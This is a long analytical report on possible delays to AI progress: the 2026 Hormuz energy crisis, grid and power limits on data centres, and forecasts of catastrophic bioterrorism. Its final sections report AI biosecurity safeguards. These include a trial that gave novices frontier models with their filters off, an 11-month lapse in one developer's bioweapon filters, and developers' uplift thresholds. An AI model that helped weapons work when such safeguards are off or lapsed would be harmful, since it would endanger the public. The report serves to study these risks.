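Epoch AI was more worried about investment. Gulf states had reportedly promised $300 billion for AI, and they own sovereign wealth funds worth more than $5 trillion. The money comes from oil and gas. In April, pipelines still carried more than 5 million barrels of oil a day around the Strait of Hormuz, but that was only about a quarter of what tankers used to carry through it. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said in March that they did not plan to change their investments.

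The Gulf's actual investment in AI, however, is tens of billions of dollars a year, while worldwide spending on AI may soon exceed $1 trillion. If investment would otherwise grow by 66% a year, losing $50 billion of that trillion would set it back by about five weeks and delay AI by about two weeks. The delays from losing Gulf investment and Gulf data centres add up to about a month, but the two losses overlap because Gulf investors are paying for many of the data centres.

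### Results by late 2026

Other forecasts that spring were gloomier than Epoch AI's, at least about energy. In March the IEA expected oil losses to deepen unless tankers started moving quickly. In May it predicted that supply would fall short of demand by 1.78 million barrels a day over the year. Some forecasters expected much higher oil prices than the war's peak of about $115. The IEA was right that the crisis would do lasting damage to energy markets. In August it was even too optimistic, expecting oil demand in the last quarter to be 0.6 million barrels a day higher than a year earlier. By November it expected demand to be 2.7 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier.

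The damage did not spread to AI chips. TSMC had a record third quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres. Higher prices can also raise revenue, but Epoch AI separately estimates that the world's installed AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The war covered the last four months of that year.

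The helium shortage does not seem to have held chipmakers back either. Qatar gets its helium from the gas it liquefies, so its helium output probably recovered about as far as its LNG shipments did. If Qatar was producing helium at half its usual rate, the world would still have been short of about a sixth of its helium in November. TSMC still sold a record amount, so chipmakers must have got enough of the remaining supply, as Epoch AI had predicted.

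Investment also continued. In June the largest technology companies were still on course to spend more than their cash flow, whereas companies that feared a recession would have been cutting back. Epoch AI had named Anthropic as a company that a shortage of Gulf money might hurt, but Anthropic began trading on the stock market in November, after what a headline in Hürriyet Daily News called the "biggest IPO".

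These results support Epoch AI's forecast but don't fully test it. Epoch AI assumed that the strait would stay closed, but a good deal of oil was getting through by autumn. Data centres also take years to plan and build, so if the crisis led investors to cancel projects in Europe or Asia, the missing capacity might not show until 2027 or 2028. Nobody knows, either, how much Nvidia would have sold without the war.

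AI chips were better protected than most products. Their makers spend little on energy compared with what they earn, so they can outbid other users for gas and helium. Governments also have strong reasons to give them priority in a shortage, and most AI data centres are in the United States, which has its own gas. Airlines and fertiliser makers lack these protections, and they were among those who had to cut back so that chipmakers and others could keep buying.

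### What a longer crisis could still do

Markets have partly adapted to the Iran war, which Ma (2026) describes as a lasting conflict in *Energy markets are adapting to the Iran war as a 'forever conflict'*, but a much worse shock is still possible. Naharnet's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast but the situation is fragile* (2026) reports that analysts consider the current ways of moving oil too costly and cumbersome to sustain. Twenty-six seafarers have died at work since the war began. Because oil inventories are lower than before the war, another full closure would push prices up faster than the first one did.

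Higher interest rates could hurt AI companies as much as higher energy prices. A company that borrows $40,000 to buy a chip pays $800 more a year if its interest rate rises by two percentage points. That is slightly more than a 70% rise in power prices would add to the chip's annual electricity bill. If central banks raised rates to fight inflation, as the Federal Reserve did after 1979, they could slow AI even without a shortage of power or chips.

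A severe recession would do more. Suppose it cut AI investment by 30% in a year when investment would otherwise have grown by 66%:

lag in investment = ln(1/0.7) / ln 1.66 = 0.70 years

AI would then be delayed by about three to four months. Gas rationing that halved Taiwan's chip output for six months would delay it by four to six weeks. The worst possibility is that the war spreads or encourages another one closer to Taiwan, because military damage to the chip factories would delay AI for much longer than a fuel shortage would.

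All of these dangers come from war, not from the world running out of oil. When more tankers could sail, world supply rose by 5.3 million barrels a day between August and October, which could not have happened if the fields had been exhausted. The crisis may leave AI with more electricity in the long run. Evans reports that Birol thinks the crisis is "turbocharging" the switch to electric power, as many governments now see domestic electricity as a matter of security.

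Wars and revolutions caused large oil shocks in 1973, 1979, 1980, 1990 and 2026, or about once a decade. If each shock delayed AI by two weeks, the expected delay would be about four days if the work takes three years, three weeks if it takes fourteen, and six weeks if it takes thirty. The expected delay would be several times longer if most shocks caused a recession as deep as the one in the example.

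## Electricity as a limit on AI growth

AI developers can't get enough electricity to particular sites by the time the chips there are ready, even though the world isn't running out of energy. Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* quotes an expert who says developers need power "on time, at the right node" (a point where the grid can supply a large customer). This shortage builds up over years and developers can plan for it, unlike a sudden fuel crisis such as the one in the Strait of Hormuz. If electricity for AI grows only as fast as the IEA expects, AI could fall two to seven months behind its current pace over three years.

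### Current and projected demand

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and 17% more than the year before. Electricity use in data centres built for AI rose by 50%. The IEA projected that the total would reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 it expected 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

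The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that its computers could draw 946 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* uses Epoch AI's data to rank sites by computing power, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Largest in November 2026 | H100 equivalents | Largest expected in 2030 | H100 equivalents |
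|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1.1 million | Stargate New Mexico | 5.1 million |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Stargate Shackelford, Texas | 4.6 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 million |
| Pryor, Oklahoma | 637,000 | Hyperion, Louisiana | 4.1 million |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.7 million |

A country can have enough electricity overall and still struggle to supply data centres, because each one needs so much power in one place. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) describes the American problem as more local than national. Goldman Sachs expects data centres to account for 8.5% of peak summer demand in the United States in 2027, up from 4.1% in 2025. It thinks Texas and Georgia are building enough power plants to cope, while Tennessee, New England and Florida are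 already critically short of spare capacity.

### Generation, turbines and transformers

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole United States is short of power. The country's generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts since 2010, to 1,318 gigawatts. But CSIS estimates that the capacity available when demand peaks has stagnated or fallen, because wind and solar farms have replaced coal plants.

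Grid operators count only the share of each plant's capacity that they can rely on at peak times. PJM, the largest American grid, counts 95% for nuclear plants, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. The capacity needed to replace one gigawatt of coal is therefore

solar: 0.84 / 0.13 = 6.5 gigawatts

gas: 0.84 / 0.78 = 1.1 gigawatts

Batteries make solar power more useful at peak times, and many utilities are building both. Gas is still the usual choice for a large new customer that needs power day and night.

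Gas plants need turbines, and manufacturers have more orders than they can fill. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but in 2025 the waiting lists ran past 2028, so CSIS thought a developer ordering then was unlikely to have power before 2030. Manufacturers could expand, as the industry has built much faster before. The United States added over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, about three times what developers were planning in 2025.

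Transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and customers, are also scarce. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that delivery times have risen from 24–30 months to four or five years, and that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned in the United States for 2026 face delays or cancellation. These figures may be unreliable, because the same article puts this year's worldwide data centre demand at more than 1,000 terawatt-hours, a level the IEA does not expect until 2030.

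### Waiting for a grid connection

A developer can build a data centre much faster than a utility can connect it. The largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, but developers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, wait up to seven years for power. A company that applied for a connection on the day it started building could have a finished data centre without power for five years. CSIS reported in 2025 that the large cloud companies could not get enough electricity even for the chips they already owned.

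Companies that don't need to be near their customers build where power is available sooner. Louisiana and Mississippi had no major data centres until they attracted sites of several gigawatts, mostly for this reason. In Memphis, xAI rented mobile gas generators because a grid connection would have taken too long, even though the generators cost far more to run than grid power.

Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Many of these projects will never go ahead, and data centre owners often request larger connections than they need at first. Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that announcing a data centre makes a claim on power but does not use any. The queue therefore exaggerates future demand,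 but speculative applications can still delay serious ones.

### Permits and local consent

Developers also need permission to build data centres, and residents increasingly oppose them. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The share who told the Pew Research Center that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer.

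On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026).

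Protests and lawsuits have also held up Stratos, a data centre in Utah that would use nine gigawatts if fully built, more than the rest of the state uses. In July, New York's governor issued an order on very large data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that the state has not decided whether the order covers a 500-megawatt project that the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are fighting in court.

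So far, opposition has probably changed where companies build more than how much they build. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects, compared with 96 large AI sites that are operating or under construction, though its list of disputes is surely incomplete. Moving can also cause delays, because a project that loses a vote near a strong grid may end up in a rural area where the power lines were not built for such a large customer.

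### The cost of a late connection

Suppose AI companies planned to increase their data centre capacity from 100 to 160 units in a year, but a quarter of the additional 60 units got power a year late. They would end the year with 145 units:

lag in capacity = ln(160/145) / ln 1.6 = 0.21 years

The shortfall puts capacity about two and a half months behind. If a quarter of the new capacity planned for each later year also arrived a year late, the lag would stay the same, because each year's delayed sites would open as the next year's were delayed. If companies cancelled those sites instead, capacity would grow by only 45% a year and would be seven and a half months behind after three years.

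The effect on AI depends on what companies do with the chips meant for the late sites. If compute was supposed to grow 2.5-fold in a year but a quarter of the new chips sat in storage, it would grow only 2.1-fold, leaving it about two months behind. If a year without growth in compute delays AI by four to six months, this shortfall would delay it by three to five weeks.

Companies could reduce the loss by removing old chips from sites that already have power and installing the new ones there. In this example, they would give up 15 units of old capacity, which provide 15% of the original compute. Total compute would then grow 2.35-fold, and AI would be only 8 to 12 days late. But they would lose any money the old chips could still have earned, and older buildings may not be able to power or cool the new chips. According to the IEA, the power that AI servers draw in a given space rose elevenfold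 between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027.

### Ways round the limit

Many developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of gas plants that American developers plan to build for their own data centres. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. Only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building, and their developers are competing with other buyers for scarce turbines.

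An on-site power plant needs spare generators because it has no grid to fall back on. The IEA estimates that it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. Anthropic recently agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of large gas generators, or $2 billion per gigawatt. At that price, generators for a one-gigawatt site would cost $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion. Each of the two largest Stargate sites will use over a gigawatt and cost about $60 billion, so the generators would add roughly 5%. Fuel, pipelines and construction would add to the cost, but a developer could easily justify the expense if it brought a site into use a year earlier.

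Generating electricity for AI also harms other people through pollution. About a quarter of the power for Anthropic's known sites will come from on-site gas, and 80% of that capacity uses simple turbines or engines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than modern gas plants. Better Data Center Project estimates that generating electricity for these sites could emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. The middle estimate of 32 million tonnes, which assumes that fossil fuels will supply nearly all of the extra demand, is slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024.

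Batteries help with sudden changes in demand. An AI data centre's power draw can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, which is hard for a gas plant to follow. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. But batteries have to recharge, so they can't replace a missing power plant. Trade restrictions have also made some of their components harder to get.

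A data centre can also get connected sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is strained. Shutting down completely for 100 hours a year would cut its working time by about 1%. Getting power a year earlier is worth that loss, at least for training, which can stop and resume. Customers using a chatbot or an AI agent would be less willing to wait. According to the IEA, flexible connections and better use of existing lines could together bring up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects onto the world's grids in the near term.

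Companies can spread one training run over several sites, so no single place has to supply all the power. Google DeepMind has already trained models this way. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *AI energy use* outlined a ten-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would need less than a gigawatt, about as much as Colossus 2 uses now. The sites would need very fast links to exchange results during training. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to such a run.

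More efficient chips save the most power. Leading AI chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year. The energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but companies have used much of the saving to offer more demanding products. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

### Epoch AI on the growth of training runs

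In 2024 Epoch AI considered power and chip production the biggest obstacles to larger training runs. It estimated that by 2030 a single site could probably supply one to five gigawatts for a run, and a network of sites 2 to 45, according to The Decoder. In August 2025 it worked with EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, to estimate how much power developers would want. Their calculation comes down to this:

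growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in training time)

Epoch AI expected the compute used in the largest AI training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year. Power demand would grow more slowly, because hardware is becoming more efficient and training runs are getting longer. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency 1.4-fold and training time 1.15-fold, power demand grows 2.8-fold. Epoch AI's full forecast was that power demand would grow 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, which would bring the largest runs to between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI did not examine in this forecast whether anyone could supply that much power.

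Newer data suggest that electricity supply has kept up so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. This growth of 2.3-fold a year is near the low end of the forecast. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, growing 3.3-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that computing per unit of power has improved by about 43% a year, close to the trend in chip efficiency.

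Known plans for 2030 fall short of this pace. If computing power at the largest site kept doubling every seven months, the largest site would reach 5.1 million H100 equivalents in early 2028, about two years earlier than on Kiplinger's list. Either growth is about to slow or companies have not yet announced the largest sites of 2030. The second is plausible because a company could start building in 2028 and still finish by 2030.

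### Whether power will bind before 2030

The main reason to expect power to limit AI by 2030 is that delays are getting longer while sites are getting bigger. A developer can find 300 megawatts in many places, but few grids can offer several gigawatts. Epoch AI has argued that longer lead times for data centres and power plants will slow the growth of compute. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the fastest scenarios for the next few years less likely, even though investment is booming. McKinsey's *Powering AI* also forecasts a short-term power shortage.

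However, AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than they do now, because it costs little compared with what their chips earn. In a December 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. BlackRock, which invests in both power and technology companies, finds that the electricity system is adapting. Some data centers are also ahead of earlier expectations. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028.

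Chips may also run short before electricity does. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. While it lasts, more electricity would add little to the world's AI compute. Epoch AI concluded that if the American government ran a single national AI project, it could find enough power for a huge training run, and that chips would be the tighter limit for a while.

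Power will therefore probably hold up particular sites before 2028 and could limit the whole industry after that. The IEA's projections give a rough idea of the delay. It expects AI data centres to use three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which is growth of about 25% a year. If computing per unit of energy rises by 40% a year, compute would grow 1.75-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold:

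lag after three years = 3 × (1 − ln 1.75 / ln 2.5) = 1.2 years

AI would then be five to seven months late. But this estimate may understate the gains in efficiency. AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, while the world's AI compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If those figures are comparable, computing per unit of energy is rising by about 70% a year, and the delay would be only two to three months. The IEA's projection also reflects shortages of chips and memory, so a shortage of power would cause only part of the delay.

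The delay might not keep growing for a technology due in the 2040s. The IEA thinks data centres could use more electricity after 2030 than it projects if manufacturers expand. Operators have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. CSIS doesn't expect new reactor designs to contribute much until the mid-2030s. Until then, grids with little spare capacity will be more likely to fail in a heatwave or winter storm, and AI could lose more computing time in a disaster than it would have a decade earlier.

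## How likely a catastrophic biological attack is

A biological attack could delay AI by making people ill all over the world, even if it damaged no chip factories or power lines. Terrorists have never come close to doing this. The three best-known cases of bioterrorism since 1984 killed five people in total. But forecasters put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.2% to 0.3% a year, and some think AI could raise it to 1.5%.

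### The record of bioterrorism

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately made 751 people ill in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, as part of a plot to swing a county election. Forty-five people went to hospital, and nobody died. Health officials at first thought the outbreak was natural, and investigators established that it was an attack only about a year later. Other small attacks may also have been mistaken for natural outbreaks.

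Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried several times in the early 1990s to cause mass illness with biological weapons. These attempts caused no known deaths. The cult did far more harm with a chemical weapon, a nerve agent that killed 13 people and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and senators in autumn 2001 infected 22 people, five of whom died. The disruption was far greater than the death toll suggests. Thousands of people took antibiotics as a precaution, a Senate office building closed for three months, and a postal centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years. The FBI put the damage at over $1 billion. It concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific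 panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove he sent the letters.

None of these cases came close to a pandemic, which grows as patients infect others. The illnesses in Oregon and in 2001 rarely spread from person to person, so the harm was limited to the people the attackers reached directly. Aum's biological attacks failed altogether.

Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War is the only state biological attack of the twentieth century known to have killed more than 1,000 people, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* No terrorist group is suspected of having killed that many with biological weapons.

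### What a short record can't rule out

Forty-two years without a catastrophic attack are compatible with very different levels of risk. If the chance of such an attack were 0.01% a year, the probability of seeing none in 42 years would be 99.6%. That probability would be 88% at 0.3% a year, 66% at 1% a year, and about 5% at 7% a year.

Extrapolating from small attacks to large ones hardly helps. One attack in 42 years killed at least five people, and a forecaster might ask how often an attack would kill five million, a million times as many. The answer depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger:

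| If attacks ten times as deadly are | An attack that kills five million happens once in |
|---|---|
| 10 times rarer | 42 million years |
| 3 times rarer | 31,000 years |
| 2 times rarer | 2,700 years |

Steinhardt found roughly the first pattern among history's great catastrophes, but we can't tell from a single fatal attack which pattern holds for bioterrorism. The extrapolation also assumes that a large attack would be a bigger version of a small one. A contagious disease could keep spreading long after the attack, so we can't reliably estimate its death toll from the 2001 attack.

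Rare attacks can account for most of the expected harm. A 0.01% yearly chance of an attack that killed 1% of humanity, or about 82 million people, would mean an average of 8,200 deaths a year. Forecasters have to rely largely on judgement, and several groups have collected these judgements systematically.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers asked about the worst outcomes only in private surveys, because discussing them might have produced dangerous information.

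Williams reports the median forecasts. In the table, each death toll must occur within five years, and a natural pathogen is one that has not been genetically engineered.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
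| Natural pathogen kills over 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.002% | 0.01% |

The two groups roughly agree about natural pandemics. They disagree most about extinction from an engineered pandemic, which the experts rated a hundred times more likely. Only seven experts answered the final survey on the last four rows. The organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with human extinction, and believe their experts were more worried than the field as a whole.

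The engineered pandemics in the table could begin with an accident or an attack. On separate questions about biological weapons, superforecasters expected two attacks by 2050 that would each kill more than 1,000 people, and the experts expected 3.4. Those forecasts imply a chance of roughly 7% to 12% a year, compared with about one such attack in the last century. For attacks that would kill more than 100,000, the superforecasters' figures for states and other groups add up to 0.19 expected attacks over the same period, or a chance of about 0.7% a year.

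The experts' median forecast for those larger attacks was zero. This is hard to reconcile with the 8% chance they gave that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their answers, or may have had other causes in mind, such as a pathogen released by an AI. Some may also have given the single most likely number of attacks, which could be zero even if the risk was substantial.

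The participants disagreed about which past events to count. Some included failed and suspected attacks, but most counted only attacks that would have met the question's threshold, which usually gave them a base rate of zero. They had more past events to count for natural pandemics. The rate they cited most often, 0.3% to 0.35% a year, implied a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, but they mostly settled on much lower figures because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health.

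### Yearly rates and the "time of perils"

A forecast for 2100 can't go straight into an estimate of delay, because the risk may be concentrated in certain decades. The economist Matt Clancy worked out yearly rates from the tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A constant chance within each period reproduces the figures that Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives:

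yearly chance = 1 − ((1 − *P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁))^(1/*n*)

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the chances that the event has happened by the start and by the end of the period, and *n* is the period's length in years. The fraction is the chance that the event doesn't happen during the period, given that it hasn't happened before. For example, the experts put the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. The fraction is then 0.92 / 0.9878, and subtracting its twentieth root from 1 gives a yearly chance of 0.35%.

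| Pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered, experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural, experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Both groups expect engineered pandemics to become more likely after 2030. Clancy takes this as weak support for a "time of perils", a period in which advances in biology allow small groups to cause mass death. The evidence is weak because most of the changes are much smaller than the disagreement among the forecasters.

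Clancy's model treats the start of this period as a single step. Before it, people face only the usual risks. After it, everyone has an extra chance *d* of dying in a biological catastrophe each year. Pausing science for a year would postpone the step by a year, at the cost of a year's worth of progress in health and income. In a simplified version, a parent weighs the effects on a child and a grandchild. The pause spares both of them a year of extra danger, but the grandchild loses the benefits:

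2*d* = *x* + *y*

Here *x* is the gain in lifetime wellbeing from higher income, about 0.125%, and *y* is the gain from better health, about 0.261%. The two sides balance when *d* is about 0.2% a year. In Clancy's preferred version of the full model, they balance at 0.12%.

Clancy estimates from the tournament that *d* is between 0.002% and 0.04%, well below either figure. At today's population, that is still an average of 160,000 to 3.3 million extra deaths a year. The case for faster science becomes much less clear if an attack could end civilisation, because the experts' implied yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'.

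A permanent step does not match the experts' forecasts very well. The rate of engineered pandemics they forecast falls by six sevenths after 2050, perhaps because they expect defences to catch up. The timing of the risk matters more than the total for estimates of delay. The experts' figures imply that the chance of such a pandemic is about 0.5% over the next three years, 4% over fourteen and 8% over thirty. The superforecasters' figures imply 0.1%, 0.8% and 1.7% over the same periods.

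### Later forecasts

The tournament ended just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that asked specifically about AI. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

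Participants then estimated how the risk would change if AI passed certain milestones. The median expert's estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

When the institute surveyed another group several months later, the median was still 0.3%, although o3 was already in use. So the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. The earlier respondents may have assumed that an AI that passed the test would also greatly help an attacker in practice.

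In October 2024, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters known for winning prediction contests, estimated the chance of various events directly killing more than a million people in a single year. It gave biological weapons a 2.2% chance of doing so within ten years, or 0.22% a year. Only three members answered, with estimates of 2%, 2% and 2.5%, so their close agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. They gave natural pandemics a 22% chance, ten times that of biological weapons.

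One of the three supported the estimate with a model that gave a probability of about 1.5% over ten years. The model allowed for the possibility that the Mongol siege of Caffa in 1346 brought the Black Death to Europe, but historians cited by Williams think the siege was probably unimportant to the plague's spread. Apart from Caffa, no known biological attack has killed anywhere near a million people.

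Converted to yearly rates, the main forecasts compare as follows:

| Who forecast it | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Biological weapon kills over 100,000 | 0.7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Samotsvety | Biological weapons kill over 1 million in a year | 0.2% |
| Tournament experts, 2030–2050 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.35% |
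| Tournament superforecasters, 2030–2050 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.06% |
| Tournament experts | Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 0.04% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of humanity | 0.01% |

The tournament's experts look like the outliers, because they gave a pandemic that kills 82 million people a slightly higher yearly chance than the 2025 experts gave an epidemic that kills 100,000. The superforecasters' answers are more consistent, since they imply that roughly one in ten of the attacks that kill 100,000 people would go on to kill 1% of humanity. Even the tournament experts' figure for the worst pandemics is only a fifth of the 0.2% a year that Steinhardt derived from history for all catastrophes on that scale.

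### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that represented the skills needed in virology.

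Access to AI did not significantly change the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Those with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. AI users often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

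With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

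The results surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 of them to predict the outcome in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would pass written tests but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab.

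After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimate includes laboratory accidents and outbreaks that kill fewer people but cause $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. They did not expect that result soon, as their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

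### Developers' judgements of newer models

The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those in the trial, and their developers treat them as more dangerous. OpenAI first did so in July 2025, when it classed ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability in its *ChatGPT agent System Card*. Anthropic had added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

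Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training carry out a catastrophic attack with known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need for a new kind of weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold.

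The judgement about the lower threshold is deliberately cautious. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed it, and that its safeguards make the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". Models are getting closer to the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it decided that the model had not reached that threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

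In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' research plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still often made errors of judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that this kind of testing would predict a sudden jump in ability.

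Anthropic's judgements also depend heavily on tests run by people, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out for Mythos 5.1. Such tests are slow, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding the risk low, though it could also exaggerate the danger to make its product look powerful. The published judgements are useful mainly for their trend, which has been towards greater concern since 2025.

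Safeguards reduce the risk only while they are working. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month lapse in these safeguards. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked several scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026), but it could not tell whether their research was legitimate (Slashdot, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*, 2026). These cases show that the filters catch some worrying work, but they are not evidence that anyone was planning an attack.

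### Whether the risk will rise sharply

Sceptics doubt that many people want to start a pandemic. Several tournament participants argued that biological weapons have little strategic value because nobody can aim them, and that attackers have easier ways to kill. A state that released a contagious disease would endanger its own population. A terrorist who wants publicity or a political concession has little use for a worldwide epidemic, and AI does not change these motives.

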